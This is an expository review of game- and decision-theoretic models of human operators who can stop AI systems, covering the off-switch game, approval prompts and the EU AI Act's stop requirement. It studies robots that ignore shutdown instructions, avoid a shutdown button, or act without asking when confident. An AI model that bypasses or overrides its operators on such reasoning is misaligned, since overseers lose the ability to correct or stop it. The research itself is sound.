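# Modelling human operators' reliability and strategic behaviour in AI shutdown and oversight

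## The person at the stop switch and the ways to model them

Human oversight of an AI system often consists of one person deciding whether the system may continue. For example, a coding agent, which is an AI system that writes and runs software on someone's computer, may propose to delete a folder. The program pauses, shows the user the command, and waits for them to allow or refuse it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of the company's plans have started in a mode where an automated classifier reviews each action instead (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users can still choose the human prompt as a setting, and it returns as a fallback when the agent can make no progress, after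 three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

The user at the prompt is an *operator*, the person or organisation that can stop an AI system or let it continue. The prompt is one kind of *stop mechanism*, a term that also covers off switches, interrupts and vetoes. A system is *asking* when it submits an action to the operator before carrying it out. The value of a stop mechanism depends on how the operator uses it, and game theory and decision theory model the operator in several quite different ways.

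### Four outcomes and two rates

Here, an action is harmful if a fully informed operator would prefer that it not run, and good otherwise. The operator can allow or stop either kind of action, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The action is harmful | The action is good |
|---|---|---|
| Operator refuses | right stop | false stop |
| Operator allows | miss | right approval |

The *catch rate*, h, is the share of harmful actions that the operator stops. The *false-stop rate*, f, is the share of good actions that the operator stops. If 10 of 100 actions are harmful, an operator who stops 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 good ones has h = 0.8 and f = 0.1. This operator is fairly good, but 9 of their 17 stops are mistakes because good actions are much more common than harmful ones.

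Psychologists study tasks like this as signal detection, in which a watcher looks for a signal and can err by missing one or by reporting one that is not there. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems the same way. Neither the catch rate h nor the false-stop rate f means much alone, because someone who refuses everything scores 1 on both and someone who approves everything scores 0 on both. Only a gap between h and f shows that the operator can tell harmful actions from good ones.

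Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, so h was 13.6%. The evidence for f is thinner. Anthropic reports that real users refuse 3% of permission prompts, but that figure includes both correct and false stops. The refusal rate equals p × h + (1 − p) × f, where p is the share of harmful prompts. If nearly all real prompts are harmless, f can hardly exceed 3%.

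Both numbers need some care because the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, and because Anthropic published the results in support of replacing the prompts. A different set-up gave a very different h. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on every action separately stopped about 60% of those 7. So h depends on the task, the interface and how visible the harm is, as well as on the person.

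### Veto, interruption and halt

A user at an approval prompt has a veto, since the action does not start until they approve it. Interrupting is harder, because the action is already under way and the operator has to notice the problem in time. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox, and it did not stop when she told it to.

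Interrupting an operation can also cause harm. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt machines, that an unwarranted press of an escalator's stop button can injure riders, and that abruptly shutting down a process plant can cause the release its operators feared. The mathematical models usually give a stop a value of zero, which suits a veto but suits an interruption less well, because a half-finished operation may be worse than either a finished one or none.

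People who work with agents mix these forms of control. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that they set limits in advance, monitor the run or review the result afterwards, and that the amount of oversight varies with risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. A limit set in advance is in effect an early veto. A review afterwards comes too late to stop the run, but it may change what the operator permits next time.

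Besides halting a single action, an organisation can suspend a training run or withdraw a model from all its users. By Perez's account, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access came back in stages, the last on 1 July. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. At this scale the parties may never agree on whether a stop was right or false, which makes h and f hard even to define. Perez also raises questions that barely come up at an approval prompt, such as who has the authority to order the stop and what evidence should justify it.

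### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, will soon require that such operators have the means to oversee high-risk systems. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to disregard or override a system's output and to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The system must also be supplied to its users in a form that lets overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

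The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal texts, postpones them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before these dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

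Article 14 sets no minimum for h and no maximum for f. It requires the ability to stop the system and awareness of automation bias. Whether that awareness changes what a tired reviewer does is an empirical question. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Perez finds gaps in the stop requirement, which leaves open who may stop the system, when, and what counts as a safe state.

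### When asking pays

Deciding when a system should ask requires putting good and bad outcomes on a single scale. *Utility* is a number that represents how much someone values an outcome. Suppose the user with the folder assigns a utility of 10 to a tidier disk, −40 to losing the only copy of some work, and 0 to deleting nothing. *Expected value* is the average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If one in ten such commands is harmful, running one without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.

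Suppose also that the AI system works for the user's utility, as much of this literature assumes. If it asks, good commands go through with probability 1 − f and harmful ones with probability 1 − h, so asking is worth

9 × (1 − f) − 4 × (1 − h).

A perfect operator lifts the value from 5 to 9. More generally, let p be the probability of harm, L the size of the loss and G the size of the gain. Asking beats acting exactly when

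p × h × L > (1 − p) × f × G.

The left side is the harm the operator prevents, and the right side is the good the operator blocks. In the folder example, the condition is 4h > 9f.

Anthropic's figures, h = 13.6% and f of at most about 3%, just about pass. With f at 3%, asking is worth 5.27, a gain of 0.27, whereas a perfect operator would have added 4. The few seconds of attention that asking takes from the user might outweigh that gain. One harmful command in ten is also a very pessimistic rate for ordinary coding. At one in a thousand, with the same h and f, the loss would have to be about 220 times the gain for asking to be worthwhile. The calculation is rough because it combines two groups of people and counts a false stop as the loss of the whole benefit, although a refused agent can often propose another route. It does show how much the value of asking depends on h and f, and models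 of the operator differ in their assumptions about where those two rates come from.

### Four pictures of the operator

The crudest model treats the stop as a random event unrelated to the merit of the action. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models an AI system that can act, ask or switch itself off, uses lightning as an example. Lightning is equally likely to stop good and harmful actions, so h = f. If it strikes with probability q, asking is worth (1 − q) × 5 in the folder example, which is less than the 5 from acting without asking whenever q is above zero. If the expected value of acting is negative, the system does better to drop the plan. Either way, it has no reason to ask. The same is true when a user clicks "approve" from habit and refuses 3% of prompts at random.

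A *noisily rational operator* does respond to merit, but errs at random, and less often when more is at stake. The parameter β measures the noise. At β = 0 the operator is always right, and as β grows without limit their choices become random. In the folder example, β = 10 gives h = 0.98 and f = 0.27, and asking is worth about 6.5. At β = 40, h falls to 0.73 and f rises to 0.44. Asking is then worth about 4, and the system does better to go ahead alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the point with an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. Under this model, a system should ask when it is unsure what the operator wants and the operator's judgement is good enough to settle the matter.

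Mistakes can also come from sound reasoning on too little evidence. Suppose the prompt shows the name of the folder but not its contents. All the requests then look alike, and their average worth is 5, so a sensible operator approves them all and catches no harmful ones, without any lapse of attention or judgement. If three commands in ten were harmful, the average would drop to −5 and the same operator would refuse everything. The system gains nothing by asking in either case, and if it has already examined the files, it knows more than the operator. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove that an AI system can do better by sometimes not asking, even when the operator is perfectly rational and wants what the system wants. Telling this operator to be more careful would not help, because they need to see the files to tell harmful requests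 from harmless ones.

The remaining approach models operators as people with their own interests, for whom reading a command takes effort. A *strategic operator* weighs that effort against what the check is likely to achieve. That depends on how the AI system behaves, and the system's best choice depends on whether the operator will check. This makes the situation a *game*, in which each party's result depends on the choices of both. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a game in which the system chooses whether to act alone or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human's oversight takes effect only if the system asks and the human oversees; otherwise the action runs.

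We can model the folder case with this game. We assume that a check is perfect and lowers the operator's payoff by 2, whether or not the system asks, and that asking lowers the system's payoff by 1. The first number in each cell is the system's payoff and the second is the operator's.

| | Operator trusts | Operator checks |
|---|---|---|
| System acts alone | 5, 5 | 5, 3 |
| System asks | 4, 5 | 8, 7 |

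A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The system asking and the operator checking is one equilibrium, because the system's payoff would fall from 8 to 5 if it acted alone, and the operator's would fall from 7 to 5 if they trusted the system. The system acting alone and the operator trusting it is another. There, the system would lose 1 by asking, and the operator would lose 2 by checking. Both would do better in the first equilibrium, but they would have to change together to reach it.

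A system that faces a strategic operator therefore has to predict whether the operator will check. If a check reduced the operator's payoff by more than 4, the operator in this example would never make one, and asking would be useless however good their judgement. The two players here want the same outcome for the folder, but in other games their aims conflict. In an inspection game, for example, one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to spend resources on a check. Such a game may have no equilibrium in fixed choices, in which case both players randomise, and some violations and some checks occur.

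## Models of operators who make random errors

Most models of an operator who errs at random start from the off-switch game. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Earlier work had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead give the robot the sole aim of maximising the operator's utility, but leave it uncertain what that utility is. If the operator reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the robot's plan is bad.

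### The incentive to ask

The robot moves first and chooses whether to act, ask or switch itself off. U is the value of the action to the operator. Acting yields U and switching off yields 0. Asking yields U if the operator lets the action run and 0 if they stop it. The operator knows U, an assumption that Garber and colleagues drop in their version of the game. The robot has only a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible values of U.

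Write π(U) for the probability that the operator lets an action of value U run, and E for an average over the robot's belief. Asking is then worth E[π(U)U]. Without asking, the robot would choose the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0. Its incentive to ask is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot gains by asking when Δ is above zero.

Suppose that the only copy of the work in the folder example is worth 50 instead of 40. Deleting the folder is then worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, so acting yields 9 − 5 = 4. A perfect operator would raise this to 9. With an operator whose rates are h and f, asking yields

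9 × (1 − f) − 5 × (1 − h) = 4 + 5h − 9f.

Asking therefore changes the value of acting by 5h − 9f.

With h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, asking yields 7.1, which is 3.1 more than acting. An operator who flips a coin has h = f = 0.5, and asking them yields 2, so the robot does better by acting alone. Asking is better than acting only if the operator's catch rate, h, is more than 1.8 times their false-stop rate, f. An operator who stops more than five in nine good deletions therefore cannot help, even if they also stop every harmful one.

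### Perfect operators and random switches

A perfect operator lets an action run exactly when U is zero or more. Asking this operator replaces every negative value of U with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average is at least 0 and at least E[U], the average from acting at once. Δ is therefore never negative, whatever the robot's belief. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, each with nonzero probability, Δ is strictly positive and asking is the only best choice.

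The theorem holds even for a very confident robot, but the incentive to ask can become tiny. A perfect operator adds 5 to the value of the folder deletion when one deletion in ten is harmful, but only 0.05 when one in a thousand is. The game has no penalty for asking, and even a small one could easily exceed 0.05. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add a penalty for each message. A robot with no uncertainty about the operator's utility then never asks, even if the operator is perfect. They advise people who want to keep a supervisory role not to penalise the robot for consulting them.

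A stop unrelated to U, such as a lightning strike, gives the robot no reason to ask. If the action runs with a fixed probability q, asking is worth q × E[U]. This lies between 0 and E[U], so asking can at best match what the robot could get by deciding alone.

A robot that knows U exactly has nothing to learn from the operator. If U is positive, the robot can get U by acting, and asking only adds the risk of a false stop, so Δ = −(1 − π(U)) × U. If U is negative, the robot can get 0 by switching off, and asking only adds the risk that the operator lets the action through, so Δ = π(U) × U. Neither expression can be positive, so the robot never gains by asking, and it loses by asking any operator who might make the wrong decision. The two expressions appear in the paper with their conditions swapped, which would make Δ never negative and contradict the result they are supposed to prove.

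### Errors that shrink as the stakes grow

Real operators fall somewhere between perfection and a coin. For the noisily rational operator, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The noise parameter β has the same units as U. An operator who faces a gain or loss of size β chooses wrongly 27% of the time. At three times β the error rate is about 5%, and at five times β it is below 1%. When an action is worth zero, the operator is equally likely to allow or block it, which does no harm because both choices have the same value.

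In the folder example, each β fixes both error rates and therefore the value of asking:

| β | Catch rate h | False-stop rate f | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 3.9 |
| no upper limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Acting alone is worth 4, so the robot should stop asking once β passes about 39. At that point the operator still catches almost four in five harmful deletions, but wrongly stops too many good ones. Good deletions are nine times as common as harmful ones, and the operator errs more often on them because less is at stake.

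The curve is convenient because one number describes the operator, but it rules out many kinds of operator. The harm in this example is five times the benefit, so a noisily rational operator must be better at stopping harmful deletions than at approving good ones. The operator with h = 0.8 and f = 0.1 is better at approving good ones, and no single β fits both rates. The catch rate would require a β of about 4.6 and the false-stop rate a β of about 36. The curve also prevents h from falling below one half and f from rising above it, so no value of β fits the 13.6% catch rate among Anthropic's testers.

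### Uncertainty against error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then suppose that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean is the robot's best guess and σ is its uncertainty. For a normal variable, a standard identity splits the value of asking into two parts:

E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)].

Here π′ is the slope of the operator's curve, the rate at which approval becomes more likely as the action gets better. The next step is to subtract what the robot could get alone. If μ is positive it would have acted, and the subtraction leaves −μ times the probability that the operator stops the action. If μ is negative it would have switched off, and what remains is −|μ| times the probability that the operator lets the action run. In either case the operator has overruled the robot's best guess, which the paper calls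 a correction. The result is

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

The term |μ| × Pr(correction) is what the expected loss from corrections would be if they were unrelated to U, for example if lightning triggered the switch. It grows with the size of the robot's best guess and with how often the operator overrules it.

The term σ²E[π′(U)] is the benefit of the operator's judgement. It is large when the robot is very uncertain and the operator's decision responds strongly to the action's value. If the average slope E[π′(U)] is negative, meaning that the operator tends to stop better actions more readily, the robot never gains by asking. For a noisily rational operator, the slope is π(1 − π)/β. This is small when the operator is very noisy, so that β is large, or when the operator stops or approves nearly everything, so that π(1 − π) is close to zero.

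The folder belief has two possible values, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of σ = 18. If the belief is instead normal with the same mean and standard deviation, and the operator has β = 10, the operator's judgement adds about 5.1 and corrections subtract about 1.7, so asking is worth 3.4 more than acting. If the robot is more certain, with σ = 5 and everything else unchanged, the judgement term shrinks to about 0.6 while corrections still subtract about 1.6, so asking is worth about 1 less than acting. The robot should then act without asking, although its belief still gives the action a 21% chance of being harmful.

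Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a robot's uncertainty about the preferences of simulated customers, which it could observe only with noise. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Beyond that point, more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to ask but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore need to match the robot's uncertainty to the evidence rather than maximise it to secure obedience, and it is hard to check from outside whether they have succeeded.

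### Other beliefs and other patterns of error

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) set out to remove the assumptions that beliefs follow a bell curve and errors follow a logistic curve. They also object that the original analysis is only partly game theory, since game theory assumes rational players and the noisy operator is not rational.

They solve this by moving the error from the operator's reasoning into the operator's aims. Suppose someone picks the better of two options with probability 0.8 and the worse one otherwise. This person behaves exactly like a rational player who wants what is good for the human with probability 0.8 and otherwise wants the opposite. Game theorists represent this kind of chance as a move by "Nature", an extra player that acts at random. Nature draws the value of the action and then the operator's aims,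 and the robot sees neither draw. The robot and the operator want the same thing in some branches of the game, while in the others one gains what the other loses.

The chance of an error may differ between good and harmful actions. Wängberg and colleagues conclude that the robot needs only five numbers: how likely the action is to be good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it is not, and the probability that the operator decides correctly in each case. In the notation used so far, these correspond to p, G, L, h and f. Asking is then worth

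(1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − h)L,

and it beats acting under the same condition as before, phL > (1 − p)fG, except that G and L are now averages over many possible values.

Asking must also yield more than switching off, which matters when an action looks bad on average. If three deletions in ten were harmful, acting would yield 7 − 15 = −8, so without the option to ask, the robot would drop the plan. An operator with h = 0.8 and f = 0.1 would allow most of the good deletions, and asking them would yield 3.3. Asking the coin-flipper would yield −4, so the robot should switch itself off. The operator's misses are now the main danger, because without an operator the robot would make no harmful deletions.

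Multiplying an average error rate by an average loss gives the right answer only if the operator is equally likely to miss large losses and small ones. A noisily rational operator errs mostly on actions that matter little, so Wängberg and colleagues go too far in presenting the five numbers as sufficient for any belief and any pattern of error. With the normal belief above (μ = 4, σ = 18) and β = 10, the average rates are about h = 0.74 and f = 0.22. The five-number formula then gives 5.9 as the value of asking, but the exact value is 7.4. The problem does not arise in the folder example, which has only one possible gain and one possible loss.

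Weighting the rates repairs the rule. The condition holds exactly if h is the share of total expected harm that the operator prevents and f is the share of total expected benefit that they block. A simple count of mistakes undervalues an operator who misses only minor harms and overvalues one who misses only disasters.

Benavoli and colleagues find the recast operator unrealistic because it models a person who errs as one who tries to minimise their own utility. They also note that the robot in this version never learns anything about the operator's preferences. The model of error is indeed psychologically odd, but this does not affect the arithmetic, which depends only on how often the operator decides wrongly. The model also does not explain why errors would be more common in some situations than in others.

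### When a robot should ignore its operator

All these models imply that a robot should sometimes act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this with the example of a toddler in an autonomous car. The car can be nearly certain about what it should do. Something may be wrong with its driving, but a toddler could hardly identify the problem or respond sensibly, so stopping the car would be much more likely to strand the child than to prevent an accident. The argument depends on the passenger's ability to judge, and they add that it would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

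Most operators are far more competent than a toddler, so the robot's own confidence matters more. In the folder example, an operator with h = 0.8 and f = 0.1 is worth asking only if at least 2.4% of deletions are harmful. Below that, the loss from the good deletions the operator blocks exceeds the harm they prevent.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small amount of human error can be enough to stop a confident robot from deferring. A robot is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking Alice first has an expected value of 40.5 if she never makes mistakes, since she would approve nine times in ten and the booking would then be worth 45 on average. Her judgement can therefore add at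 most 0.5.

Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she likes the hotel. The value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε, and the robot does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The answer could mislead because the robot misheard it, or because Alice is lying, deceiving herself or bargaining. At any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot stops asking.

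Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem about the perfect operator to a well-known result on the value of information. The result is that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who can still choose freely after receiving it. Neth objects that a robot that asks in the off-switch game learns the operator's decision and also commits itself to following it. With ε at 2%, the robot would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer if it could still choose afterwards, but it would book the hotel whether she said yes or no. It would still have an incentive to listen, but this would be of little use to the operator because the robot would ignore a refusal.

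The robot is arguably right to carry on, because it has good reason to think that Alice likes the hotel, so a refusal is quite likely to be a mistake. Neth accepts this for a robot with a reasonable belief. But the game was meant to make robots safe without requiring designers to specify human preferences correctly. If the robot defers only when its initial belief is suitable, the designers have to get that belief right instead, and it is presumably just as hard to specify as the preferences.

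Neth also questions whether the robot would choose to receive the information, even from a perfect operator. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one of them may avoid free evidence because it could be misleading. This argument depends on how designers build future systems, which nobody knows, while the argument about errors assumes only that the operator is sometimes wrong.

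### A robot that misjudges itself or its operator

The robot's decision depends on its belief about U and its estimate of the operator, and either may be wrong. Suppose that 10% of folder deletions are harmful but the robot believes that 1% are. With an operator who has h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, it calculates that asking is not worthwhile, so it acts alone and gets an average of 4 instead of 7.1. It would make the same mistake with a correct belief about the deletions if it mistook this operator for a coin-flipper. If it instead mistakes a coin-flipper for a good operator, it asks and gets an average of 2 instead of 4.

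Asking needlessly loses at most the good that the action would have done, here 9, whereas failing to ask can lose up to pL, which grows without limit as the possible loss grows. For a veto, where stopping yields zero, this is a reason to have the robot ask somewhat more often than it would if it followed its own estimates. The reason is weaker for an interruption, because interrupting can itself do harm.

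*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a robot whose code may contain an error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) models, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility and learns about it from the human's behaviour. Carey's robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. The code has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes the robot calculate the bad outcome as +54 instead of −50.

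Carey's faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the human recommends. It treats the recommendation as evidence about which of two values applies, but calculates that both are better than the safe option. The error coincides with the bad outcome 5% of the time. This lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5, more than the rest of the game can add. Adding an instruction to shut down does not help, because the robot interprets it the same way. The robot assumes that the human errs less than 1% of the time, so the failure does not result from assuming that the human is unreliable.

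If the designers instead make the robot shut down on command regardless of its calculations, the human can secure an average of 0.9 by recommending the safe option and ordering a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can. Carey also tries giving the robot as much utility for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's utility, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

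A robot could also test itself before it stops deferring. In one scheme, it obeys for a trial period, checks how well its model predicts the human's instructions, and acts independently only if the predictions are accurate. Carey replies that the test depends on the model being tested. If the robot cannot tell two actions apart, its predictions may look perfect by its own model while it chooses the worse action every time. If one of those actions is shutting down, it could ignore shutdown instructions permanently.

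Carey concludes that a stop mechanism should work even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. It should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, and the robot should have no incentive to remove it. *Human Control* (2023) illustrates how much a value-learning robot otherwise has to get right. It proves that such a robot obeys shutdown requests under a set of conditions, which include that the human never requests a shutdown when none is needed (f = 0) and that the robot knows everything the human has observed. The conditions are sufficient and may not all be necessary, but few real operators would meet them.

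### Robots that learn, and more than one robot

In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about the human's utility. Benavoli and colleagues also model how the robot forms that belief. The human first sends a set of preferences between pairs of options, which the robot uses to estimate the human's utility. The robot then acts, asks or does nothing. The human's valuation of each option includes random noise, so their choices are nearly random when two options are close in value and reliable when the values are far apart. The probability of choosing one option over the other follows a curve that differs only slightly from the logistic one.

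The main results carry over. If the human is perfectly rational, asking is always at least as good as the alternatives. If the human makes errors and the robot has no uncertainty, asking is never the best choice. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility never asked. Three other versions, which used different approximations to represent their uncertainty, all sometimes asked, and the differences between them were fairly small. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise against building such robots on models that output only a single prediction.

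In this game the robot wants what the human wants, so the human generally has nothing to gain by sending false preferences, and answers mislead only because of noise. Neth's robot cannot assume this, because real people sometimes bargain or bluff. The result also requires both players to know the distribution from which Nature draws the human's utility. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier paper on the same model, acknowledges that this is unlikely in practice. Representing uncertainty is therefore necessary if the operator makes errors, but it does not protect against a robot that is uncertain about the wrong things.

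With a single robot, more noise in the operator's decisions always makes asking the operator less valuable. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) finds that this is not always true with two robots. Each robot in the paper's model can take one of two actions or ask the operator to choose for it. The operator follows a fixed strategy and decides rationally with a certain probability. In the simplest case, each robot has a best action that does not depend on the other robot, as with two industrial machines that are unsure which resource each should process. Both robots then ask the operator when they are uncertain enough about the operator's preferences and the operator is reliable enough.

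The pattern changes when the robots are unsure whether their interests conflict. In the conflicting game, each robot's best action depends on what the other does, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the Nash equilibrium can be mixed. Dable-Heath and colleagues found regions where a robot asks more often as the human becomes less rational. They call this counterintuitive and do not explain it. A likely reason is that in a mixed equilibrium each robot's probabilities must keep the other robot indifferent between its options, so they need not follow the quality of the human's advice. An operator overseeing several robots could then not infer from frequent requests for approval that the robots rate the operator's judgement highly.

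## Models of operators who lack information

The operators in the previous section know what an action is worth to them but sometimes choose wrongly. Operators who lack information, like the user who saw only the folder's name, do not make fewer mistakes as the stakes grow.

### When each side sees half of the evidence

Garber and colleagues extend the off-switch game to operators who lack information. The moves and the shared payoff are the same, but the state of the world is now random, and the AI system and the operator each observe something about it. The game lasts one round, asking the operator does not reduce the payoff, and both players know the rules and how likely each state is.

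In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The AI system has obtained code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0. Only the AI system has examined the code. Not running it is worth 0, and running it gives both players these payoffs:

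| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI system always asks. For a user on version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so they approve. Both decisions are correct on the evidence, yet the user stops one of the two good combinations and allows one of the two harmful ones. This gives h = f = 0.5, the same rates as deciding by coin flip. Asking is still worth 1 on average, compared with 0.5 for always running the code and 0.25 for a coin flip, because the user blocks the smaller benefit and allows the smaller harm. Weighted by value, the user prevents five sixths of the harm and blocks three eighths of the benefit.

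The AI system does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is worth +1 on average if it always runs. If the AI system asked about it, the user would block it when it would gain 3 and allow it when it would lose 1. With modern code, the user's version determines whether the code should run, so the user decides correctly. These strategies raise the average payoff to 1.75, higher than any other pair. A single player who saw everything would get 2.

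The AI system therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time. A user who knows its strategy can also infer from a request that the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the operator knows everything relevant that the AI system knows, the system can always ask the operator without losing anything. If instead the system knows everything relevant that the operator knows, it never needs to ask. Both results hold even if neither side sees the whole state.

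### Why better information can reduce asking

Between these extremes, one might expect a better-informed operator to receive more requests. A variant of the file example has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, A and B:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version, they refuse on 1.0 and 1.1 and approve on 2.0. The AI system's best strategy is then to always ask, which gives an average payoff of 1.

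A user who sees the full version number does best by refusing when it is 1.0 and approving otherwise. This policy is right for code B but wrong for code A, where it blocks a gain of 1 and allows a loss of 2. The AI system therefore runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, which raises the average payoff to 4/3. With the extra information, the user is better off and receives fewer requests.

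Taking information away from the AI system can have the same effect. In another example, an assistant that cannot distinguish some bugs from many asks less often than one that can, because it treats a case where the user's advice would help the same as one where it should go ahead without asking. How often the assistant asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it and the user work together.

### When a few words are worse than none or many

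The obvious remedy is for the AI system to describe what it has seen. In the original file example, a one-word message saying whether the code was legacy or modern would let the user decide every case correctly, and the average would reach 2. In general, if the AI system can pass on its whole observation, always asking is an optimal strategy.

A channel that carries only part of the observation can make the AI system ask the operator less often than it would with no channel. In the example below, the AI system sees which of three plans it has, and the operator sees which of four situations applies. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

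| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| Situation 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| Situation 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Situation 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

With no messages, the best strategy is to ask every time. The operator cannot tell the plans apart, so they approve only in situation 4, and the payoffs over the twelve combinations add up to 30.

Suppose the AI system can now attach one of two labels to a request. It uses one for plan 1 and the other for plan 2, so the operator can approve each plan in exactly the situations that suit it, which yields 15 per plan. The system runs plan 3 without asking, which adds 9.5, for a total of 39.5. To ask about plan 3 as well, it would have to reuse a label, and if plans 2 and 3 shared one, the total would drop to 39. With a third label, the system would again always ask, and the total would be 41.5.

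This table rescales the example that Garber and colleagues use and raises the payoff for plan 3 in situation 3 from the equivalent of 1 to 1.5. With the original payoff, asking every time ties with asking only about plans 1 and 2, so the printed example does not quite prove their claim. The increase fixes this. One can make requests as infrequent as one likes by making plans 1 and 2 rarer and raising their stakes in proportion.

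### The warehouse robot

In the examples so far, the operator can work out what a request implies. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, examines what happens if she does not. A contextual bandit is a repeated decision problem in which an action in one round does not change the situation in the next, although the players can learn from it. In Tong's game, the AI system knows the quality of the action it proposes, and the operator knows how much she values each outcome.

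A warehouse robot proposes to quickly retrieve an item from the top of a storage rack. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, but the operator on the floor cannot see this.

| Outcome | Value to the operator | Probability, sound bracket | Probability, failing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1000 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Item drops | −700 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Normal pick | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
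| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Pick 30% faster | +500 | 0.80 | 0 |

The retrieval is worth 0.8 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = 430 on average if the bracket is sound, and −0.7 × 1000 − 0.2 × 700 = −840 if it is failing. Stopping the robot is worth 0. The operator knows that the chance of a failing bracket is 30%, so to her the retrieval is worth

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

The average value is positive, so she trusts the robot. She would oversee it only if the chance of a failing bracket were above 430/1270, or about 0.34, where the average value reaches zero.

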